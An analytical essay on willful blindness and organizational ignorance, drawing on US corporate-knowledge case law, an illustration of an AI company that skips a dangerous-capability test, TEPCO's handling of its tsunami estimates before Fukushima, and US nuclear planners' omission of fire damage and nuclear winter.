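The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch takes a position between Browning's and Hellman's. He argues that willful ignorance is sometimes, but not always, as culpable as knowledge. In his view, much depends on how badly people failed in their duty to inform themselves before acting. Equal blame seems right for Sham, who could have protected SEB's rights with one sentence to his attorney and had no good reason to leave it out. It would be harsh on a courier who was too frightened of his employers to open the trunk.

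Neither view offers much guidance on how hard a person must look when nothing has yet made the danger probable. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan, writing about self-deception in 1982, argued that our duty to scrutinise a belief grows with the harm we might do by acting on it. A hiker who is fairly sure a berry is edible may taste it if alone, but should check before feeding it to a school party. On Linehan's principle, people can be at fault for not examining a comfortable belief even if they hold it sincerely and think it probably true. This standard is much more demanding than Alito's, and it covers the self-deceived as well as the willfully ignorant.

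### When each employee knows a part

American courts generally attribute an employee's knowledge to his employer, so a company is easy to convict if one employee knew all the relevant facts and did wrong in the course of his job. Conviction is harder when no single employee knew them all. The theory of collective knowledge solves this problem by combining what separate employees knew and attributing the total to the company.

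The leading case was the prosecution of the Bank of New England, which had failed to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 as the law required. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough went to a branch and handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Each time he left with a single bundle of cash worth more than that. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until a grand jury demanded its records. The judge instructed the jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". They convicted the bank on all 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers who had stood trial with it.

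Judge Bownes (1987) upheld the verdict in *United States v. Bank of New England*. He reasoned that large companies divide their work into small pieces, and that dividing their knowledge in the same way should not let them escape liability. The bank had argued that combining its employees' knowledge punished it for poor internal communication, which it said was negligence at most. But the combined knowledge alone did not establish that the bank had acted willfully. For that, the jury had to find either that a particular employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties.

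There was evidence of both. A teller testified that Patricia Murphy, a head teller, knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff found his visits odd and guessed he was a bookmaker. The bank had also told its branches in a memo that they must add a customer's transactions together. The prosecution therefore hardly needed to combine the knowledge of A, B and C, and the case is a weaker precedent for doing so than its fame suggests.

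List and Pettit's committees help explain why the collective knowledge theory makes judges uneasy. When a committee reaches a conclusion that none of its members accepts, the members have at least voted on the premises. Under the theory, a court draws the conclusion for the company afterwards, even though the people who held the premises may never have met.

In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to treat a company as knowing everything its employees knew between them. Science Applications had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working with companies involved in such recycling. A jury found that it had made false claims for payment, and tripled damages and added penalties brought the award to about $6.5 million. The trial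 judge had let the jurors pool the knowledge of every employee. The appeals court set aside the fraud verdict, objecting that this would let the government prove fraud from "scraps of innocent knowledge", even against a company that had made reasonable efforts to find its conflicts. It upheld the separate finding that Science Applications had broken its contract.

In the 2009 tobacco appeal, the same court had expressed doubt about inferring a company's intent to defraud by comparing its public statements with what its employees collectively knew. It distinguished the *Bank of New England* case partly because the proof of intent there had depended on particular employees. The court also had a better option in the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government and defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If a contractor's structure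 prevented it from learning that its claims were false, the government may be able to use that structure as evidence of either. An arrangement like Philip Morris's routing of research results through Switzerland would then count against a company, but an ordinary division of labour would not.

### Directors who never asked

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. This duty of oversight is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or by ignoring the warnings such a system produces. Showing that the system failed is not enough to win the case. As the law firm Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains, shareholders have to show bad faith, for instance that directors "were conscious of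 the fact that they were not doing their jobs".

For years such suits almost always failed. Then the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. According to VanHofwegen's summary of *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the shareholder who sued said the reports had apparently never reached the board and were not mentioned in its minutes. Delaware's Supreme Court revived his suit in 2019. *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), by the law firm Jones Day, stresses that the claim concerned monitoring of "mission critical" matters. Food safety is plainly one of these for a company that sells only food.

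Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Shareholders alleged that the board had no way to oversee safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021), in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*, allowed most of the claims against the directors to proceed. She dismissed those against the company's officers, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The suit settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*). In both suits, the judges ruled only on whether the allegations were strong enough to proceed, not on whether the directors had done wrong.

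One advantage of Delaware's rule over *Global-Tech* in cases of catastrophic risk is that shareholders need not prove that a director thought a particular disaster likely. It can be enough to show that the company's survival depended on safety and that the directors knew they had no way of hearing about safety problems. But any money recovered goes to the company, not to the victims, and shareholders usually sue only after people have died and the share price has fallen. A board also usually meets its duty under *Caremark* if it receives regular safety reports and discusses them, even if it then takes a bad gamble.

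### A test declined at 5%

Suppose that a law forbids anyone to release an AI model knowing that it has a catastrophic capability. Managers at an AI company think there is a 5% chance that the model they are about to release could guide an untrained person through making a virus able to cause a pandemic. A six-week test would settle the question, but they decide not to run it. They release the model and say that they know of no catastrophic capability. Outsiders later discover that the model can guide someone through making such a virus.

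A prosecutor who charged the company with willful blindness would fail on the first part of the test, because the managers thought the capability only 5% likely to be present. Courts have not fixed a percentage for "high probability", but the English scholar Glanville Williams, whom both Browning and Alito quoted, would find willful blindness only where it can "almost be said that the defendant actually knew". The managers' belief falls well short of that. They knew there was a risk, but Alito refused to accept a known risk as a substitute.

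The size of the disaster makes no difference to this result. If the model has the capability, suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will use it within a year to kill a million people. The expected number of deaths from releasing it untested is then

0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 500.

Few companies would knowingly accept 500 expected deaths to save six weeks. But "high probability" depends only on how likely the fact is, so the threshold is the same for a pandemic as for a trunk full of marijuana. By contrast, under Linehan's principle, the managers' duty to check would grow with the number of people at risk.

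A company can also keep its suspicions below the threshold by stopping its tests early. Suppose a cheap screening test raises an alarm for 90% of models with the capability and 10% of models without it, and the managers start at odds of 1 to 19 that their model has it. If repeated tests are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds by 9, the ratio of 90% to 10%.

| What the company has done | Odds that the capability exists | Probability |
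|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One test, with an alarm | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Two tests, each with an alarm | 81 to 19 | 81% |

Managers who cancel the full test after two alarms may well be willfully blind. Those who cancel it after one probably are not, and those who never screen the model are even less likely to be. The doctrine therefore puts people at greater legal risk once they have investigated a danger far enough to become alarmed, which gives others a reason not to start investigating. Manufacturers who might have to disclose what they find have much the same incentive.

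Another obstacle is that the Model Penal Code's drafters meant its high-probability rule to cover existing facts, not the future results of what a person does. Whether the model can help someone make a virus is an existing fact, at least once the company has finished training it, but a pandemic caused with its help would be a future result. The doctrine could therefore apply to a law against knowingly releasing a dangerous model, but not in the same way to a law against knowingly causing mass death.

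Recklessness suits the case better. A reckless person need only know that a risk is substantial and unjustified and take it anyway, and a court can consider the size of the harm and the ease of avoiding it when judging both. A surgeon may justifiably accept a 5% risk of killing a patient who will otherwise die, but an airline that thought there was a 5% chance of a cracked wing would have no excuse for flying. The AI company looks more like the airline, since six weeks of testing would remove most of the doubt. Its lawyers could still argue that 5% is not substantial, that the estimate was little more than a guess, or that delay would have let a less careful rival take the market. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese courts also disagreed about how likely a catastrophe must be before managers have to act.

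Recklessness is enough for liability only where lawmakers have made it so, as they did in the False Claims Act. Our invented law requires knowledge, so the company would go free. And if prosecutors must wait until the risk has killed someone, they will be too late to prevent a pandemic. A duty to test avoids both problems, because the company breaks it on the day it releases the model untested, whatever its managers believed. The regulator has to prove only that the law required the test and that the company did not do it.

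### What a court would want to see

If the managers' true estimate was well above 5%, willful blindness is a real possibility again, and the case depends on evidence of what they thought and did. A court would look first for estimates written at the time. An internal message putting the chance at 70%, followed by a memo at 5% with no new data in between, would suggest that somebody had adjusted the number to suit the release date. But managers who had sincerely persuaded themselves of the lower figure could still invoke the Model Penal Code's exception for actual belief.

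The second part of the legal test requires an act of avoidance. A company that had never planned to run a test could say that it merely failed to investigate, which some courts would accept as a defence. Cancelling a scheduled test is harder to explain, especially the day after a worrying preliminary result. Telling staff not to record their estimates would also be strong evidence of avoidance. So would hiring an outside evaluator, withholding the information that would show him where to look, and then publishing his reassuring report, which would closely resemble the fryer case.

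The defence would offer innocent reasons, and some might be good. The test might have been unreliable, or the specialists to run it might have been unavailable. Hellman's argument could also apply if the only convincing test required the company to produce working instructions for a dangerous virus, which might then leak. A court could check such reasons against the company's behaviour. Cost would be a poor explanation if the company routinely ran equally expensive tests for faults that would annoy paying customers. If the company thought the test was too dangerous, the court would expect to find that someone had looked for a safer one.

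Another question is whose belief counts. One safety researcher may have thought the capability 90% likely, while the executives who declined to test for it thought it 5% likely. No one person then both held the belief and avoided the test. A prosecutor could convict the company only by adding the researcher's belief to the executives' decision, which is very close to the kind of addition that the D.C. Circuit rejected. The case would be much stronger if an e-mail showed that she had told them her estimate.

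## The Fukushima plant's owner and the tsunami estimate

In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which it had prepared for less than 6 metres. It asked an engineering society to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of more than 15 metres into the plant. TEPCO had looked for the danger and found signs of it, so the dispute is about why its managers then wanted more research.

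Three of the six reactors were running that day. The earthquake and tsunami cut off the outside electricity and nearly all the plant's own alternating current, according to the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. The reactors lost their cooling, explosions hit three of the units, and more than 110,000 people left their homes.

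### From 3 metres to 15.7

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) traces how the tsunami estimates changed. Heights are measured from the local reference sea level, and the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was about 10 metres above it.

| Date | Basis of the figure | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest known tsunami, from the Chilean earthquake of 1960 | 3.1 m |
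| February 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–5.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation, with an earthquake off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | over 15 m |

After the 2002 revision of the tsunami estimate, TEPCO raised pumps and made buildings more watertight. The company thought the new estimate was cautious because it was nearly twice the old one. But TEPCO had assumed that no large tsunami would start in the deep-sea trench off Fukushima, since none had been recorded there. In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima.

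TEPCO's staff could easily see that this would raise the estimate for the plant. The company left the matter to the Society of Civil Engineers, which began calculating the odds of large tsunamis in 2003. The society had so little data that it relied partly on a vote among experts, and the results depended heavily on which experts voted.

In 2006 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plants, held a study group on flooding. A trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what increasingly high waves would do to reactor 5 and which countermeasures would help. In hindsight, TEPCO judged some of these countermeasures useful, but nobody seriously considered them at the time.

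New earthquake guidelines that September required operators to recheck their plants using the latest knowledge about tsunamis. TEPCO therefore applied the Headquarters' opinion to Fukushima Daiichi in 2008 and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Staff estimated that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen. Managers decided that they could not verify the calculation and asked the Society of Civil Engineers what kind of tsunami source to assume. TEPCO's 2013 account dates this request to June 2009, but its August 2011 timeline puts it in 2008.

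By then TEPCO also had a draft paper about a tsunami in the year 869, and it ran calculations on that tsunami in December 2008, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In August 2010 the employee coordinating the work worried that waiting for the society would cause further delay, and TEPCO formed a group to study countermeasures.

TEPCO told NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster, that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres. Masaru Kobayashi, head of the agency's earthquake-safety section, said he had not seen the estimates before. Greenpeace's report *후쿠시마의 교훈(영문)* ("Lessons of Fukushima") accuses company officials of concealing the 2008 study and dismissing it as "unrealistic". In 2009 NISA had heard about the research on the tsunami of 869, but it apparently did not receive the 15.7-metre estimate until nearly three years after the 2008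 study.

### Why an improvement looked like a confession

For decades Japanese utilities and officials assured the public that a serious nuclear accident would not happen. Critics call this the "safety myth". It helped win consent for reactors in a country that remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but it made later safety improvements awkward, because a company that built a higher seawall would have to explain why it had already called the plant safe.

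The same confidence affected emergency planning. The government's emergency centre for the plant was about 5 kilometres away and had no air filters. A ministry pointed this out in February 2009, but NISA took no concrete steps, and staff had to abandon the centre during the accident.

Critics dismissed TEPCO's first full account of the accident, in June 2012, as self-justification. The government's inquiry complained in its final report, *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, that TEPCO had not examined contradictions between employees' statements and the physical evidence. The company then set up a task force to study its own organisation.

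That October, TEPCO (2012) conceded that it had feared an immediate shutdown if it disclosed its tsunami studies. It had also avoided further measures against severe accidents (those that damage the reactor core). Admitting that such measures were necessary might have hurt it in court, alarmed the plant's neighbours and strengthened the anti-nuclear movement. Opponents of the Ikata plant in western Japan had sued to cancel its licence. The utilities' federation strongly opposed a government proposal to make severe-accident measures compulsory, partly because it thought new rules would help such plaintiffs.

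These fears also led engineers to consider mainly sea walls, because they assumed that only complete protection would satisfy residents and regulators. A wall was expensive, so they wanted firm proof before asking for the money. To justify waterproof battery rooms and backup power sources, TEPCO would have had to say that water might get into the plant. The company now thinks these measures might have prevented the worst of the radioactive release.

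TEPCO asked similarly narrow questions about accidents abroad. After a flood cut the power at France's Blayais plant in 1999, TEPCO's staff looked at the cause of the flood and concluded that Japanese designs already allowed for the worst conceivable waves. They did not ask what would happen if one of their plants lost all power for any other reason. They treated a blackout at a Taiwanese plant in 2001 the same way, and the authorities accepted their report.

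A diagram of causes in TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012) includes a "Desire that we hope it is safe enough" and the worry that "Explanation is required if we admit it is not safe". The desire is a fair description of self-deception, and the worry is a motive for it.

These admissions call for some caution. New managers were describing the failings of their predecessors at a time when the company needed public trust to restart another plant. Fear of a shutdown was also only one of five underlying reasons TEPCO gave for its errors about tsunamis, and the others were more ordinary, such as excessive paperwork and poor communication between departments. The staff who estimated wave heights did not realise that water above ground level could lead directly to a severe accident, although TEPCO had learned in the 2006 study group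 that a tsunami could knock out all power. Still, the company had little reason to invent the admissions, because plaintiffs could use them against it.

### Company and regulator

Japan's parliament set up its own commission, NAIIC, whose chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster". The commission held 900 hours of hearings and concluded, according to Nuclear Engineering International, that the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, amounted to "regulatory capture", meaning that NISA served the company it was supposed to control. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission's conclusion that those responsible "effectively betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents".

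The commission also found a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO" (quoted in International House of Japan, 2026). For example, TEPCO itself found that its risk management committee had discussed tsunamis only as a threat to the plant's licence.

TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, reassured each other. TEPCO's managers thought obeying the rules was enough, and NISA accepted the company's reports that its plants were safe. This resembles what Roy Dings calls social self-deception, in which people use one another to maintain a belief. The 15.7-metre estimate fits that description less well, because NISA had not seen the figure and so could not help TEPCO dismiss it. Normalization of deviance also explains little here, because the plant had no history of minor tsunami damage for people to get used to.

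Japan replaced NISA with a more independent regulator in 2012, but utilities still have reasons to keep unfavorable estimates from it. In 2026 the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric Power resigned because the company had manipulated earthquake data for two reactors, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*.

### The case for waiting

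TEPCO's managers had reasonable grounds for doubt in 2008. The Headquarters' opinion departed from earlier views, and no known tsunami supported it. TEPCO said in its defense in December 2011 that the trial calculations were based on hypothetical assumptions. It had also checked tsunami estimates by Fukushima and Ibaraki prefectures in 2007 and 2008, and neither exceeded the height it had already planned for. The Society of Civil Engineers was an obvious choice to consult because it had written the industry's method.

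The 15.7-metre estimate also looks better in hindsight than it was, because its close match with the actual height was partly luck. The 2011 earthquake was of magnitude 9.0 and released about 16 times as much energy as the magnitude 8.2 earthquake the Headquarters had described.

However, the lack of any record of a huge tsunami did not come close to showing that the danger was small enough to ignore. Tsunami research for that coast covered about 400 years, while nuclear plant designers generally felt free to ignore only events rarer than once in a million years. If huge tsunamis struck at random once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 400 years would be e^(−0.4), or 67%. Even if they struck once in 133 years, the chance would be 5%.

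### One calculation, opposite rulings

Three former executives, Tsunehisa Katsumata, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, stood trial for negligence over deaths connected with the accident. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, and an appeals court upheld the acquittals in 2023 (The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*). Katsumata died in October 2024. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court let the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto stand, according to CNIC's *News Watch*.

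Shareholders sued the same three men and Masataka Shimizu, a former president, arguing that the executives could have prevented the disaster by heeding the research and, for example, putting an emergency power source on higher ground. The defendants replied that nobody could have predicted the risk (TerraDaily's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025)). In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered the four to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, thought to be the largest civil award in Japanese history. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025.

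The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a March 2026 review, mentions no later ruling in the suit.

The courts' disagreement is better explained by the different precautions the judges had in mind than by the standard of proof. Criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil ones, but two civil courts also disagreed with each other. In the criminal case, the prosecution argued that the executives should have shut the reactors down until the plant had better defences. The trial court would not impose such a drastic duty without a well-founded forecast, and it did not think the Headquarters had supplied one.

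In 2022, the civil court considered the Headquarters' opinion reliable enough to require some action. It accepted that consulting the engineers was reasonable, but not that the plant could be left unprotected while they worked. It found that watertight doors and similar measures could probably have prevented the accident. The High Court disagreed, ruling that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" requiring immediate measures (MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025)). JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that the court held the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

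"Foreseeable" therefore meant different things. A forecast can be too doubtful to justify closing a plant but good enough to justify fitting watertight doors. No judge had to decide whether the executives thought a giant tsunami was highly probable, as the American test for willful blindness would require, but the evidence suggests that the executives did not think so.

Suits against the government raised a different question, whether preventive action would have stopped the accident. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable (The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026)). An Osaka court followed that ruling in September 2026, finding a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened anyway (Adnkronos' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026)). A defendant's failure to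 act can help its case in such suits, because plaintiffs cannot prove what a seawall would have stopped if it was never built.

TEPCO itself keeps losing in court. The Osaka court ordered it to pay 103 plaintiffs about 90 million yen, and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports another order that October. By the latest count at that time, more than 22,600 people had still not gone home. Japanese law holds nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents, but the damage from Fukushima far exceeded what TEPCO could pay, and the state had to rescue it.

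### When study replaces a decision

Further study helps managers decide if they can say in advance which results would make them act and when they expect an answer, and if they take whatever cheap precautions they can while they wait. If they would carry on unchanged whatever the study found, or if they treat the wait as a reason to do nothing, they are using the study as a substitute for a decision.

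Some rough arithmetic shows how much the precautions matter. Let q be the chance that a disputed forecast is right, p the yearly chance of disaster if it is, t the number of years, L the loss and r the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent. The precaution is then worth

q × p × t × r × L.

Suppose a manager in 2008 gave the Headquarters only a 10% chance of being right, and thought that, if it was, a giant tsunami would come once in 1,000 years. Take the 13 trillion yen of the 2022 award as the loss. Precautions that would halve the loss during a three-year study are worth

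0.1 × 0.001 × 3 × 0.5 × 13 trillion = about 2 billion yen.

On the same assumptions, a wall that worked perfectly for 20 years would be worth 26 billion yen, close enough to TEPCO's cost estimate to make the choice difficult. Doubt about the forecast was a good reason to study the question before building a wall, but a much weaker reason to leave the battery rooms unsealed if sealing them cost less than about 2 billion yen.

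TEPCO's request to the Society of Civil Engineers passes part of this test. The question mattered to the design of the plant, and in March 2011 the company was planning to present a new assessment that October, so the study might eventually have led to action. But TEPCO had known of the 15.7-metre estimate for more than two years without protecting the plant against a higher wave, even after its coordinator warned of delay. Gaining time may not have been the managers' reason for requesting the study, but the study let them keep running the reactors without admitting that the plant might be unsafe.

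## What nuclear-armed states left out of their damage estimates

TEPCO's managers had a tsunami estimate that they doubted, but for decades American nuclear war planners had no comparable estimate of fire damage. They calculated what each bomb's blast would destroy and left out the fires it would start, although fire could ruin a larger area. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford historian Lynn Eden concludes that the United States therefore underestimated the damage its weapons would do and built far more of them than its own war plans needed.

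A nuclear explosion releases much of its energy as blast, a wave of compressed air that crushes buildings, and much of the rest as intense light and heat. The heat arrives first and ignites paper, furnishings and wood over a wide area at almost the same moment. The blast wave then puts out some flames but starts other fires in the wreckage. When thousands of fires burn at once, the hot air rising above them pulls in cooler air from all sides. This wind feeds the flames and can merge them into a single mass fire, or firestorm.

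*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarises Eden's example of a 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Less than a mile away, the blast would add 36 pounds per square inch to the normal air pressure of 14.7. Within tens of minutes, fire would engulf 40 to 65 square miles, or everything within about four miles, and kill everyone there. People sheltering in basements would die from heat or carbon monoxide.

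Eden considers it a very conservative estimate that fire doubles the damage. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage. Since area grows with the square of the radius, fire would damage 4 to 25 times as much area as blast.

### Measuring blast, dismissing fire

The emphasis on blast began with the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. In Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire*, the physicist Harold Brode recalls that some American surveyors who studied the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki after the war complained that fire damage made the blast harder to assess. By the early 1950s, Air Force analysts were giving each type of target a "vulnerability number", which let them predict blast damage with considerable accuracy. Nuclear tests refined these numbers. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, the testers made a house highly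 fire-resistant so that it would not burn before the blast knocked it down.

The analysts knew that nuclear explosions could cause mass fires, but thought there were too many unknowns to predict them. Eden attributes this to an "organisational frame", her term for an organisation's settled way of defining and solving problems. The Air Force first chose to measure blast, so it paid for blast research, trained blast experts and wrote its procedures around their results. Fire then looked unpredictable partly because nobody had put the same effort into predicting it. As in Vaughan's account of NASA, competent people could create a dangerous gap by following normal procedures.

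Others in government did expect fires. In 1952, analysts at RAND, then the Air Force's civilian research arm, warned that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. Officials up to President Truman heard their findings. In late 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, Navy chief Admiral Arleigh Burke, and President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, objected that the first national nuclear war plan counted only blast damage. Burke told his fellow admirals it was "certain that there will be many firestorms".

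The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, which had written the plan, concluded the following June that firestorms "may or may not occur", and gave Nagasaki as an example of a city that had not had one. Eden disputes this, citing the MIT scientist Theodore Postol, who argues that Nagasaki's sloping valley acted like a fireplace, drawing the fire uphill.

Brode began working on how to predict fire damage in the late 1970s. In 1983 he and Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large fire will reliably follow, despite uncertainties about the weather. They thought predictions of fire damage could be as reliable as those for blast. Over the 1980s, Brode and his colleagues developed a method for including fire in the war plans. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled further research in the early 1990s. He called fire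 "gravy" that "just makes everything worse," and considered it unpredictable and the new method unnecessary.

The Pentagon later showed some renewed interest. Brode wrote a guide to nuclear fire for another defense agency in 2000, according to a document list from the Nautilus Institute. But in 2023 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, still counted fire among the less well understood effects of nuclear weapons. The Academies found that the Pentagon's models concentrated on immediate effects and military objectives, according to Diaz-Maurin (2024), in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*.

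### A gap that suited the Air Force

If Eden's explanation is complete, the planners were at most negligent, not willfully ignorant, because none of them wanted to leave fire out of the damage estimates. But the omission benefited the Air Force. According to the summary of Eden's *City on Fire* (2004), ignoring fire let planners "demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary".

If targets cover 120 square miles and planners credit each weapon with destroying 20, they need six weapons, ignoring overlap. If they also count fire, and it doubles the area each weapon destroys, they need only three. The head of the planning staff also commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, so he had an interest in the larger number. Burke had an interest too, because he had opposed giving the Air Force control of the planning. Rivalry between the services explains Kistiakowsky's criticism less well.

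Higher estimates of destruction might also have been unwelcome because the plan was already frightening. The plan Kistiakowsky described to Eisenhower did not account for fire, yet the president confided to an aide that it had "frightened the devil out of me".

The best evidence of deliberate avoidance is a February 1957 letter by John Morse, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission. Morse wrote that a Pentagon study had found that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted a bomb's full effects. He said the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. If he was right, someone knew of the finding and concealed it. But Morse mentioned fallout, not fire, so the letter does not show that fire damage was the reason for suppressing the study.

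Planners also had a respectable reason to leave fire out. An officer who must guarantee that a target is destroyed may sensibly count only the effects he is sure of and treat the rest as a bonus. But leaving out fire makes an estimate of civilian deaths too low. Planners would have been blamed for a target left standing, which may be why they guarded against that error and not against underestimating deaths.

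Reviewing Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in *Physics Today*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman accused her of alleging a conspiracy to hide something that specialists had long known. Eden replied in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that he had misreported her work, including the yield and detonation height of the bomb in her main example. Her explanation does not need a conspiracy. If Zimmerman is right that specialists knew about fire, the planners' omission of fire damage is harder to blame on immature science.

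Habit seems enough to explain the early years. It is a weaker explanation after 1960, when the defense secretary had raised the objection, and weaker still by the early 1990s. Colley then chose not to learn more, stopping research meant to make fire predictable on the grounds that fire was unpredictable. Still, his remark about gravy suggests indifference more than fear of the answer, and no document made public by 2004, when Burr reviewed the record, shows that he wanted to protect the size of the arsenal.

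### Smoke and cold

Smoke from burning cities could also cool the whole planet. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated that a nuclear war could burn a million square kilometres of forest and produce 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. The smoke would block between half and 99% of the midday sun across the northern hemisphere, according to Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?*. A year later, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues added burning cities to the calculation and called the result "nuclear winter". They found that temperatures on land could fall far below freezing. In a companion paper, biologists warned of failed harvests and extinctions.

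In a 1985 report to Congress, US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted that a nuclear war could cause severe cooling but stressed how uncertain this was. He concluded that the possibility strengthened the case for the government's existing policies, including deterrence and missile defense. He had looked at the evidence, so this was not willful ignorance, though it is difficult to see what finding would have changed the policy. A 1988 UN study concluded that the climatic effects put every country in extreme danger, however far it was from the explosions.

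Scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower air, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years. The amount that gets there is roughly

area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel × share of soot lofted.

If each of these five factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be up to 2⁵ = 32 times too high or too low. Independent errors would usually partly cancel, but competent scientists could still honestly reach very different answers.

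Researchers disagree most about the climate effects of a regional war. Some estimate that a war between India and Pakistan would put about 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and disturb the climate for about 12 years. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated such a war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause much cooling. The climatologist Alan Robock and others replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material.

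The Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* argues that scientists tend to divide by employer on this question, and that incentives within the nuclear weapons complex have shaped its scientists' judgment. The other side has aims too. Robock told Diaz-Maurin that he hoped a new UN study would speed up adoption of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, though neither side's motives are evidence of how high the soot would rise.

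Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute sponsored by the military command in charge of American nuclear forces, told a National Academies committee in 2023 that the United States should not let Russia and China think that environmental worries had left it "self-deterred". Robock took this as an admission that the nuclear establishment has an interest in pretending that its weapons are usable. Yeaw did not go quite that far, since a government can study a danger in secret and appear unworried. But such a government would have reason to dislike a public study.

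### What the National Academies found in 2025

Yeaw was testifying for a study that Congress had ordered in its defense legislation for 2021. The agency that maintains America's nuclear warheads paid for it. The National Academies' resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), reviewed the chain of events from the explosions to the effects on society. It confirmed that smoke from many large fires could block sunlight for years, damage the ozone layer and reduce harvests, but it did not estimate how much cooling or how many deaths any particular war would cause.

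The committee did no modelling of its own, and its mandate excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for other researchers, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumed countries would use about half their stockpiles. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than today's arsenals would allow. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

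The National Academies considered scientists' understanding of the climate relatively robust, but found weaker understanding of fire and its emissions, ecosystems, and the behaviour of people and economies. Researchers know less about how much flammable material there is in cities than in the countryside, and existing models cannot reliably predict how fire would spread through rubble. Its committee called the overall modelling effort insufficient and recommended that American agencies have different research groups run the same scenarios and compare the results.

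One of the largest gaps is therefore in knowledge of urban fires, which the war planners had declined to study. Brode's research would not have settled the climate question, because he wanted to predict damage to targets, not the height of smoke. But if the military had studied urban fires for decades, it would probably have left better data.

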